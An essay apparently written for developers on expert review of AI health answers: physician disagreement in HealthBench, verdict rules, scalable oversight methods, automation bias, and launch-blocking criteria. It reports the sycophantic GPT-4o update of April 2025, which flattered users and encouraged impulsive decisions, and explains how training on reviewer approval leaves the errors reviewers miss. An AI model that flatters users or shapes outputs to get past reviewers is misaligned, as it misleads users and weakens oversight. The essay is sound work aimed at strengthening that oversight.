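
### 186 physicians

In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI answers to health questions, physicians judged whether an answer met a single criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 pairs of one answer and one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

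Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated that the physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the yes-or-no labels, the criterion for 15.8%, and everything else for 81.8%. The 2.4% means that a typical physician's pass rate was within about 7 percentage points of the average, so few physicians were especially harsh or lenient.

The 81.8% includes differences in whether the answers themselves meet a criterion, because the analysis had no separate term for the case, so it isn't the share of disagreement that nobody can explain. The rest of the 81.8% is a mixture of slips and differences of opinion about particular answers. The data can't separate these two because 94.1% of cases had only two graders and nobody graded a case twice.

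The study is more informative about which cases split. Other physicians had already tagged some of the conversations by type of uncertainty:

| Type of conversation | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| True medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

The odds of physicians disagreeing were 2.55 times as high when context was missing or wording was ambiguous, but true medical uncertainty made no difference. A likely reason is that physicians who know the evidence is unsettled can agree that an answer should mention the uncertainty. But if a user doesn't give their age, each physician has to assume one, and their assumptions may differ.

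The tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and vague questions may also come with harder criteria, such as those about seeking context, on which physicians split most often (30% of the time). But *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) tested the effect directly and found that giving evaluators the missing context raised their agreement by 3 to 10 percentage points and sometimes changed which model won. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also traced most disagreements in preference data to underspecified tasks or to the style of the response.

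### Why the studies seem to conflict

The 2.4% and the psychiatrists' 0.087 to 0.295 measure different things. The 2.4% is low because physicians were about equally strict, while the psychiatrists' figures are low because they disagreed about the answers. The HealthBench pass rate of 77% allows a closer comparison. Two physicians who passed answers at random at that rate would disagree on 35% of cases. The real physicians disagreed on 22.5%, which gives a kappa of about 0.36, higher than the psychiatrists' figures but still modest.

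Pooling many criteria also hides stable differences between experts. Psychiatrists B and C differ by only 0.12 points across all eight factors, yet C is 1.41 points stricter on boundaries and 0.79 points more lenient on severity of harm. In an analysis of overall strictness, they would look nearly interchangeable. When Borgohain and Mariathas accounted for how each physician applied each criterion, the share of variation attributed to the criterion fell by half. If that half reflects physicians' habits with particular criteria, those habits account for about 8% of the variation, three times as much as overall strictness.

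In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite evidence that finer rating scales produce more of it. But a yes-or-no question doesn't always reduce disagreement. With a pass mark of 3 on boundaries, A would pass all 360 answers and C would fail at least 92% of them. With a pass mark of 2, they would agree on nearly all of them.

The number of raters limits what each study can support. Jafari and colleagues call their study an existence proof, and it shows convincingly that qualified psychiatrists can share a scoring guide and still apply different standards to hundreds of answers. But one psychiatrist out of three could represent anywhere from 1% to 91% of the profession. With 186 physicians, HealthBench can show that general harshness varies little, at least among those OpenAI recruited, but not what any of them would insist on in a conversation about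 suicide.

Psychiatry may be harder to judge than general medicine, but that can't be the whole explanation. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six mental health clinicians judge 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians judging each one. The clinicians used a form with 30 specific items and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that works for several raters.

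The six clinicians had some advantages over the psychiatrists. They got feedback after every 30 conversations, and the chatbots' behaviour varied enough to make differences visible. All six worked for Spring Health, which developed the test, so they may share habits that outside clinicians lack. Jafari and colleagues warn that long training can produce conformity instead of independent judgment. Even so, clinicians evidently can agree about suicide risk once someone has decided what they should look for.

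### Working through a disagreement

Suppose a chatbot answers the question about the two medicines with "Stop the simvastatin while you take the clarithromycin, and start it again when the course ends." One pharmacist passes the answer and another fails it. Before arranging a debate between them, the developer should rule out the explanations that are easy to check.

**Rechecking for slips.** The second pharmacist may have misread which medicine to stop. A few weeks later, the developer can show both pharmacists their own verdicts and reasons again, mixed with undisputed ones so they don't know which are disputed. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this with four people, mostly students, who had labelled 500 pairs of sentences and given a reason for each label. At least a month later, they no longer accepted 11% of their own reasons. Dropping those raised agreement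 from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only the labels that most of the other raters accepted gave 0.69, but deleting minority views raises agreement even when the minority is right.

The developer should also have each expert judge 50 or so outputs twice. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time. At that rate, two experts with identical standards would also split on about 25% of outputs, slightly more than the HealthBench physicians did. Those annotators weren't physicians, but neither 2026 study included repeat ratings, so neither can say how much of its disagreement was inconsistency. (C's 332 scores of 2 were clearly no accident.)

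**Supplying missing context.** The first pharmacist may have assumed that the user had already spoken to the prescriber. If the developer knows whether this is true, it should tell both pharmacists. If the user never said, the developer can give both pharmacists the same assumption or ask them whether the chatbot should have found out.

The criterion "Gives safe advice" is too vague, so the developer can replace it with "Tells the user not to take the two medicines together" and "Tells the user to speak to a pharmacist or prescriber before stopping a prescribed medicine". Both pharmacists will then agree that the response meets the first criterion but not the second.

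It helps to look for a pattern in the disagreements first. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a test of AI safety in cancer care, two oncologists gave the same label to 34 of 50 cases. Nine of the 16 disagreements came from the ten cases labelled "insufficient information". Clarifying that label would be a better start than asking the oncologists to reconsider all 16.

**Experts can discuss the disagreements that remain.** In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had radiologists exchange anonymous written comments about disputed chest X-rays, so that a senior or forceful colleague couldn't dominate. Two rounds resolved 88% of disagreements.

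Experts can resolve a disagreement without reaching the right answer. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical experts judge passages from chatbot answers, then read other reviewers' comments and revise their verdicts. Some who had initially seen no error then marked one. A comment can point out a real mistake, but it can also persuade reviewers when it is wrong. The developer should save the verdicts from before the discussion and ask anyone who changes their mind to cite the evidence that convinced them.

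Even when neither pharmacist has made a mistake, they may still disagree about whether a chatbot should ever tell a patient to pause a prescribed medicine. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes noise, which developers should fix, from disagreement rooted in people's beliefs and experience, which they should record. The record should state each position, the reasons for it, and whether the difference would change what a patient does. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) makes this last distinction for disputes between cancer specialists.

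### Choosing a rule for the verdict

Some disputes will still be unresolved when the developer has to decide. The developer should choose a rule for handling them before anyone knows which answers the rule will block.

In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 answers are dangerous. Each of three experts catches 75% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, and they make their mistakes independently:

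| Rule | Dangerous answers stopped | Safe answers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One expert decides | 75 | 990 |
| Majority of three | 84 | 277 |
| Any of the three can veto | 98 | 2,683 |

A majority vote lets 16 dangerous answers through, while a veto stops more than a quarter of the safe ones. A sensible compromise is to hold back any answer that an expert flags until the experts have discussed it. Experts share some blind spots, so adding experts will help less than the table suggests.

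Duggan and colleagues compared rules on real disagreements. Two separate panels of three radiologists read each of 1,100 chest X-rays, and the researchers measured how closely the panels' verdicts matched under each rule:

| Finding | Single readers | Majority | Veto | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

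A veto works well for fractures because they are easy to miss but easy to confirm once someone points them out. Radiologists who disagree about fluid in the lungs usually see the same thing but draw the line in different places, so discussion helps. The figures measure whether a second panel would reach the same verdict, but both panels could still be wrong. The pattern probably carries over to AI answers. Reviewers could miss a dangerous drug combination but easily confirm it once someone points it out, while they could all notice an answer's bluntness and still disagree about whether it is "too blunt for an anxious patient."

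Majority voting does worst when most reviewers miss the same kind of small error. Cecil and Freedman's first reviewers, a mix of medical professionals, students and AI researchers, individually caught only 21% of the errors marked in the reference labels, which medical experts had helped to settle. If three such reviewers worked independently, a majority would catch 11% of the errors, and 51% would be caught by at least one reviewer. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), a majority of three retina specialists also missed 11.9% of the cases of moderate or worse diabetic eye disease that the panel recognised after discussion.

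Adjudication by a senior expert is quick and makes one person answerable for the verdict, but seniority is weak evidence of being right. *Automating Clavien–Dindo classification with large language models in percutaneous nephrolithotomy* found no link between urologists' years in practice and their agreement with the reference answers, though the study was small and nearly all of them did well. In Bentley's panels, each with one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists, the psychologist was in the minority in only 7 of 113 two-to-one splits, so letting the psychologist decide would have changed few verdicts.

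A senior adjudicator must at least see everything the original reviewers saw. For *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, two gum specialists settled 5 of their 12 disputes by discussion and passed the other 7 to a more experienced colleague. Data-protection rules kept that colleague from seeing the patients' records and X-rays, so the colleague decided the hardest cases with less information than the two specialists had.

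The remaining option is to keep each expert's label separate. This preserves the most information, but it doesn't say whether to release the answer.

### Two standards and one answer

Averaging experts' ratings can produce a rating that none of them gave. On the psychiatrists' scale for severity of harm, 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely, 3 means that the answer could cause limited or reversible harm, and 5 means no foreseeable harm. If one psychiatrist rates an answer 1 and another rates it 5, the developer records an average of 3, a moderate risk, although neither psychiatrist judged the answer that way.

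When two of Bentley's clinicians disagreed, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other, which made up 27.5% of disagreements. Bentley and colleagues let the most serious fault determine each rating rather than averaging within it.

Training on comparisons can also hide disagreement between experts. If half the experts strongly prefer answer A and half strongly prefer answer B, the Bradley-Terry model gives the two answers equal scores, as it would if every expert had tossed a coin.

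Jafari and colleagues conclude that disagreement is information a developer should keep. They argue that averaging experts' labels is a policy choice nobody consciously makes. For example, strict rules about disclaimers may reduce over-reliance on chatbots, but they may also drive away people with no other support. The researchers recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start, storing labels by approach, and treating strong disagreement as a reason for caution or human review. Xu and Jurgens describe models that learn to predict each rater's labels separately, including one that lets the developer choose the mix of raters, like picking a jury. Choosing the mix makes the policy choice visible, but each expert has to label enough outputs for the model to learn from.

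Experts' accounts of how they judge also need checking against their scores. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals. Giving the model an expert's stated criteria in addition to their background information made the imitation worse for seven of the nine. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so some may have described their reasoning as neater than it was.

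The practical objection to keeping experts' conflicting labels is that a chatbot user gets only one reply. A developer that stores three labels and lets its training software determine the result has still made a choice, but doesn't know what it chose. A named person responsible for the product should make the decision after hearing from patients as well as experts, because psychiatrists, for example, have no special authority over how much support a lonely person should get from a machine.

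One answer can often meet both standards. A short reminder that the user is talking to an AI would satisfy C on that point, and A said nothing in the interviews that rules it out. B's worry that a cold or generic answer makes people close the chat is a good reason to test the wording on users.

When the standards really conflict, the developer has to compare what happens if each side is wrong. If the pharmacist who insists on a phone call is too cautious, the patient wastes ten minutes. If the other pharmacist is too relaxed, a patient may stop a medicine they needed. The stricter rule is clearly better there, but not always in a conversation about self-harm, where the person may stop talking if the chatbot replies only with a hotline number. Jafari and colleagues suggest favouring experts whose approach suits the product, which works for a crisis service but not for a general chatbot with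 every kind of user.

The developer should then write its decision into the rubric. After that, the pharmacists report whether an answer tells the user to ring first and no longer vote on whether it should. The developer keeps the dissenting pharmacist's reasons on file, because it will need to reopen the question if users start reporting that they couldn't reach anyone and took both tablets.

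## Reviewing work that experts cannot fully check

Review gets harder when the model knows more than the reviewer, which is no longer unusual in medicine. The physicians on OpenAI's June 2026 panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's health answers above other physicians' answers and found fewer failures in them. The model missed fewer warning signs and, more surprisingly, was less likely to give advice unsuited to the local healthcare system.

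HealthBench Professional, a test that OpenAI released in April 2026, gives a figure for the gap. According to *MDIA* (2026), it contains 525 tasks selected from 15,079 real conversations between clinicians and a chatbot. Physicians wrote the rubrics. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* lists the scores:

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
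| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, which can search medical literature | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and internet access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, and *MDIA* warns that such scores can't replace clinical trials. Rubrics also tend to reward completeness, so a doctor who writes three good sentences loses points for leaving out things they knew. But about a third of the tasks came from doctors trying to make the models fail, which should have put the models at a disadvantage. The change has also been quick, since doctors could still improve the models' answers in September 2024 tests on the first HealthBench, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports.

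### What an outperformed reviewer can still judge

A pharmacist can notice a wrong dose in a model's answer even if their own answer would have been worse. They may also know that the local clinic doesn't offer the blood test the model recommends, and they can check whether the cited guideline contains the advice.

The pharmacist can no longer certify that the answer has no other errors. A developer can defend the claim that two pharmacists checked every dose and citation and found no errors, but not that experts confirmed the answer is correct. The pharmacist also can't reliably choose between two answers if the difference depends on something they don't know.

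Before the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. If each conversation got one rating, they found fault with about 28 responses. The true number of faulty responses depends on the share that doctors notice, which the 99.6% figure doesn't measure. It would be about 37 if they notice 75% of them, and about 111 if they notice only 25%.

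Training on reviewers' approval can make that approval less informative over time. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that such training leaves behind the errors reviewers are least likely to catch. Their subject is AI systems that do safety research, but the argument applies wherever reviewers have blind spots, as did the crowd raters who approved persuasive wrong answers.

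Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80. Training on their verdicts removes 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20. The model now makes 28 errors, and the same reviewers catch only 8 of them, or 29%. A developer that tests its reviewers with planted copies of the original 100 errors will still measure a catch rate of 80%.

### Scoring non-experts against experts

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tried sandwiching, the design that compares what non-experts achieve with a model's help to an expert standard. Participants answered specialised exam questions and questions about a story too long to read in the five minutes allowed. They could consult an AI assistant that often made mistakes.

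| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either the model or people alone, but they were overconfident. When the combined vote on an exam question reached 99% confidence, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues left out one participant per task who, unaided, did better than the model. They also showed everyone the correct answer after each question, which real supervisors never see.

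*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the exam data and found that people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the gain may therefore have come from people simply answering the questions they could and copying the model's answers to the rest. That strategy stops working when the model can answer every question the person can.

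The design also needs trustworthy answers to score against. The 2022 study used existing answer keys instead of live experts. If the experts behind a key are right 90% of the time, a team that answered every question correctly would score 90%, while a team that matched the key, mistakes included, would score 100%. Sandwiching therefore can't test whether a method works on questions that are too hard for the experts.

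Developers can sometimes test a review method against a standard that doesn't depend on expert opinion, such as a later biopsy result or whether a program runs correctly. They then have to assume that a method that works on questions with a known answer also works on questions that nobody can settle.

### When each specialist knows only one part

Some work is too broad for any one expert to check fully. A patient's breathlessness might come from the heart, the lungs, the blood or anxiety, and a heart specialist may only be able to rule out the heart. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial judgments.

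Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist's field. For every question, the developer picks one of the K specialists at random and asks whether the correct answer lies in their field. If the specialist says yes, the developer learns the correct answer. Otherwise, the developer can only rule out one option.

Let A be the model's accuracy, and let h be how often the model chose the option that the specialist ruled out. If the model is right, it can't have chosen that option. If it is wrong, it chose one of the K − 1 wrong options, and since the specialist ruled out one of these at random, the two match with probability 1 / (K − 1). So

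h = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

which rearranges to

A = 1 − (K − 1)h

If reviewers rule out one wrong option on each four-option question, which they can do without knowing the right answer, a model that chose the ruled-out option 10% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%.

The estimate is correct on average but imprecise, because any sampling error in h is multiplied by K − 1. If the developer asks specialists about 400 four-option questions, they will confirm the answer to about 100 and rule out one option on about 300. For a model with 70% accuracy, the 300 partial answers give a standard error of 5.2 percentage points, twice what 300 full answers would give. Yin and colleagues recommend combining the partial answers with the confirmed ones, which reduces the standard error to 3.4 points here.

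To match the precision of n full answers, the developer needs

n × (1 + (K − 2) / A)

partial ones. That is about four times as many with four options and 70% accuracy, but 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

Yin and colleagues tested the mathematics on existing datasets, using answer keys instead of specialists to rule out options. On US medical licensing questions, 300 partial answers gave an average accuracy of 92.7% over three runs, matching the full answer key. On a broader test of professional and academic knowledge, the average was also close (77% against 78%), but the three runs had a standard deviation of 12.5 points. For a model assigning Japanese company reports to one of 16 industries, the estimated accuracy was 10.8% using partial answers and 19.4% using full answers.

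They also used partial answers to guide software that searches for better ways to organise AI agents. The resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three tests, so the signal from these answers is good enough to improve a system as well as measure it.

Specialists make mistakes, and these distort the accuracy estimate more for better models. If specialists wrongly rule out an answer in their own field 5% of the time, then with four options, a model with 70% accuracy will appear to have 67%, and one with 95% accuracy will appear to have 90%. This is a problem because the method is intended for models that outperform individual experts. Yin and colleagues point to existing techniques for handling biased or mistaken specialists, but haven't added them yet.

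The method also assumes that each question has one right answer in one specialist's field, but that is false in many dangerous cases. A heart specialist may see nothing wrong with simvastatin, and an infection specialist may see nothing wrong with clarithromycin, but taking both puts a patient at risk. To review that kind of answer, a developer needs either a pharmacist, who routinely checks drug combinations, or the two specialists working together.

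### Giving reviewers AI help

A developer can also give reviewers an AI assistant that finds sources, criticises the answer or splits long work into smaller checks. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of help at Google DeepMind. Crowd raters and an AI fact-checker judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, while individual raters were right 75.1% of the time.

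On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, however, people did better, with 71.3% against 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues then gave raters different amounts of help with the 280:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
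| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Showing raters evidence without a verdict was the only kind of help that improved overall accuracy. When several raters saw the evidence and voted, accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%.

The evidence stopped helping once raters had practiced enough to reach 82.7% on the whole set unaided. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them worse. Experts start with more skill than these raters did, so a developer shouldn't assume that an assistant that helps a crowd will also help experts.

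AI criticisms can point out flaws that a reviewer would have missed, but the reviewer must still judge whether each criticism is right. Jain and colleagues cite work in which the AI critic CriticGPT outperformed individual people, and people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. In their own experiment, raters did no better or worse when they were shown two AI arguments for opposite verdicts.

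Splitting the work makes each judgment easier. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an AI that claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser can check some of the schedule's requirements at random. If one of 20 requirements is broken, ten checks have only a 50% chance of finding it, so spot checks work best when a mistake would show up in many places.

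More checks also mean more chances for error. An organiser who gets each check right 99% of the time and makes all 20 will wrongly reject a sound schedule 18% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that several small checks can be more reliable than one big one, but only if splitting makes each check easy enough to offset the added chances of error. AI played both roles in their simulations, so the results don't show how people would perform.

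They also cite earlier experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges varied widely, and their combined verdict was unreliable. If a financial report assumed an interest rate of 3% in one chapter and 5% in another, reviewers who each read one chapter would approve both, so someone still has to check how the parts fit together.

### Confirmation bias and confident advice

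It is hard to keep doubting an assistant that is usually right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs.

Recchia and colleagues studied how these biases affect people who supervise AI. In their first experiment, 192 people answered two-option questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, with help from an AI that they knew was right most of the time. The AI answered 75% of the questions correctly and the participants answered 71% correctly, so they would have scored higher by always copying its answers. Half of the participants first read AI arguments for both options. This made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but not significantly more accurate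 overall.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. They were paid at least $17.50 a question. Their answers were right 73–74% of the time, while copying GPT-4 would again have scored 75%. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. The freelancers weren't experts and the models were old, but the result suggests that time spent on review is not good evidence of quality.

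Experts gain more from AI advice, though they can defer to it when they shouldn't. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin conditions, then showed them an AI's answer with passages from its sources. The physicians could change their answers, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

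Chanda and colleagues then looked at cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 2 of 25 cases when none of the passages seemed to support the AI, and in 15 of 23 when at least one did. The numbers are small, and questions with convincing passages may also have been harder. Still, the physicians had read and rated each passage, and a passage can concern the right disease and drug without proving the answer.

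Training in AI use doesn't solve this. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT about invented cases, and those whose ChatGPT answers contained planted errors did significantly worse. Explanations may not solve it either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with a visual explanation.

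In all these medical studies, physicians were solving cases, not reviewing an AI's answer. Reviewers face an extra problem, because the assistant may make the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer, and its approval will then look like a second opinion.

### Safeguards for assisted review

As with automated scores, reviewers should record their own judgment before they see the AI assistant's view. They may still defer to the assistant, as Chanda's physicians did after answering first, but the developer can then count how often reviewers abandon a correct judgment for wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes this count as a way to measure automation bias.

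Experts may do slightly worse when they answer before seeing the AI's opinion. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues), a 2026 trial with 70 clinicians, found average scores of 85% when clinicians saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they answered first and 75% without AI. The overall difference between the two orders could easily be chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps. That may be a good reason for doctors treating patients to see the AI's opinion first, but a reviewer looking for the AI's mistakes needs an independent view more than a slightly higher average score.

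The assistant shouldn't be shown the reviewer's judgment either. When Everett's AI was given the clinician's three diagnoses, its own list included all three in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it wasn't given them. A reviewer could easily mistake that repetition for confirmation.

The reviewer should record a judgment first, then see the evidence, and only then see any AI verdict. For each important claim, the reviewer can copy out the sentence in the source that proves it, or write "none". This takes longer than ticking "supported", but makes it harder to accept a source just because it covers the right topic.

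Warnings can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which had errors planted in the advice. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light based on three other models' ratings of the advice. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly range from 1.4 to 13.9 points. But the light would turn green on any error that all three models share.

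The developer should also test the assisted reviewers on answers whose faults it knows, including some where the assistant gives wrong advice. It should compare their verdicts with the results of simply accepting what the AI says, as Recchia and colleagues recommend. Suppose the assistant judges 95 of 100 test answers correctly and the reviewers who use it judge 94 correctly, perhaps because they caught one of its mistakes and added two of their own. The developer is then paying expert rates for slightly worse verdicts. It would do better to send experts the cases where the assistant is least confident, along with a random sample of the rest, and disclose that AI alone judged the others.

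## Giving expert findings the power to stop a release

A developer can still release a model after experts find a fault in it. OpenAI did something similar in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, even though some of its own testers had doubts about it. The update turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

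According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of each user, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless individually can cause harm when combined. Suppose the main reward scores honest criticism of a bad plan 2 points above flattery, while a reward based on users' clicks scores flattery 3 points above criticism. If the developer only adds the click reward at half weight, criticism still scores higher by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 points. If it only cuts the main reward's weight to 0.7, criticism scores higher by 1.4 points. If it makes both changes, flattery scores higher by 0.1 points.

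OpenAI's fixed tests generally looked good, and the trial users liked the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were partly about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test and trial results than to these impressions.

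The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users and also validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday, April 28 it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It later said that launching the model was the wrong decision.

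*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a clearer warning. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI, however, wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged the problem. Both accounts could be true if nobody turned the discussion into a formal finding that the people deciding on the launch had to answer.

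### How much one case can show

The case shows that user approval can override a correct warning from testers, and that a trial can miss a fault that users complain about within days of release. It doesn't show that testers' impressions should usually take priority over user approval.

A tester's comment that a model update feels "slightly off" gives an executive very little to act on. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its account doesn't mention how testers felt about the others. OpenAI should have taken their unease very seriously if this was the only update that bothered them, but the unease was uninformative if they had felt the same way about all five.

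The testers were model designers rather than clinicians, but they were arguably the right experts to judge a fault in the model's manner. A psychiatrist might have recognised sooner that constant validation is dangerous for someone with delusions, but the case provides no evidence on that.

Even the cause is uncertain. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a model designer at the company who said the update had launched with a system message (the model's standing instructions) that had unintended effects. The two explanations are compatible, but both come from OpenAI, which made the mistake.

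### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as a reason to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early, and public notes on small updates that would include known limitations.

OpenAI had tests for sycophancy within months. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model on a fixed set of conversations, a fall of 64%. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which can teach a model to get good scores instead of being candid. The similar results in real use are therefore reassuring, unless the same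 automated judge produced both sets of figures.

It is much harder to tell whether these tests can stop a release. By November 2025, OpenAI was also testing new models for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on the fixed test and apparently in the user trial too. OpenAI released it. The company said the model still did better than the August version and that it would investigate further.

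Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported larger drops from the previous model. On deliberately difficult tests, the share of acceptable responses fell from 86.7% to 70.3% for gore and from 85.7% to 80.6% for sexual content. OpenAI released the model with an extra safeguard against graphic erotic content and stricter protections for users it believed were under 18. That may have been sensible, but the card lists no pass marks, so an outsider can't tell what score would have stopped the launch.

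OpenAI has partly kept its promise about public notes. Its *Model Release Notes* now cover even small changes in tone. The entry for a voice update in June 2025 listed known limitations, including rare sounds resembling adverts, but the entries for four updates to Instant models between February and May 2026 list none. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced the alpha phase, or any launch it blocked because of a model's behaviour, though it would have little reason to publicise a blocked launch.

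Commercial pressure has not gone away either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A promise to block launches is only useful if the company keeps it under this kind of pressure.

### A procedure that can stop a launch

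The developer should write its blocking criteria before anyone sees the results, because a fault looks more tolerable after a successful user trial. Each criterion needs a measure, a limit and a consequence. For a health chatbot, one criterion might be "If two pharmacists confirm a critical error in the release sample, the developer delays the release until it has fixed the error and drawn a new sample."

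Comparing a new version only with the current one is not enough. If the rule lets each update be 4 percentage points more sycophantic than the last, five updates can add 20 points without breaking it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version OpenAI restored in its rollback was also too sycophantic, but the company didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. A fixed upper limit on sycophancy would have exposed the problem.

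A named reviewer should have the authority to stop a release that breaks a criterion, and that person shouldn't also be responsible for the launch date or user growth. A senior executive may overrule the reviewer, but only in writing. The record should include the executive's name, the evidence, the reason for launching anyway, and the result that would make them withdraw the model. The last item is the most useful because it gives the people monitoring the release something specific to look for.

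Reviewers also need a way to raise concerns that no criterion covers. When they raise one, the release should wait a few days while someone turns the concern into a test. The following example uses invented dates and numbers to show how the April 2025 warning might have gone.

On Monday, the testers report that the new version feels off. The named reviewer asks each of them for three conversations that bothered them, runs the same prompts through the current version, and compares the answers, finding that the new version praises nearly everything.

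On Tuesday, the team writes 200 prompts that a good adviser would object to, such as a hopeless business plan, a furious message to a relative, or a decision to stop taking a prescribed medicine. On Wednesday, the current and new versions both answer all 200, and raters who don't know which version wrote which answer mark the answers that endorse the bad idea. The current version endorses it in 20 answers and the new version in 50.

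That is a rise from 10% to 25%. Treating the two sets of answers as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 200) = 3.7 percentage points

so the true rise is plausibly between 8 and 22 points. Twenty prompts with similar results, 2 endorsements against 5, would have proved very little, which is why the team spends a day writing more.

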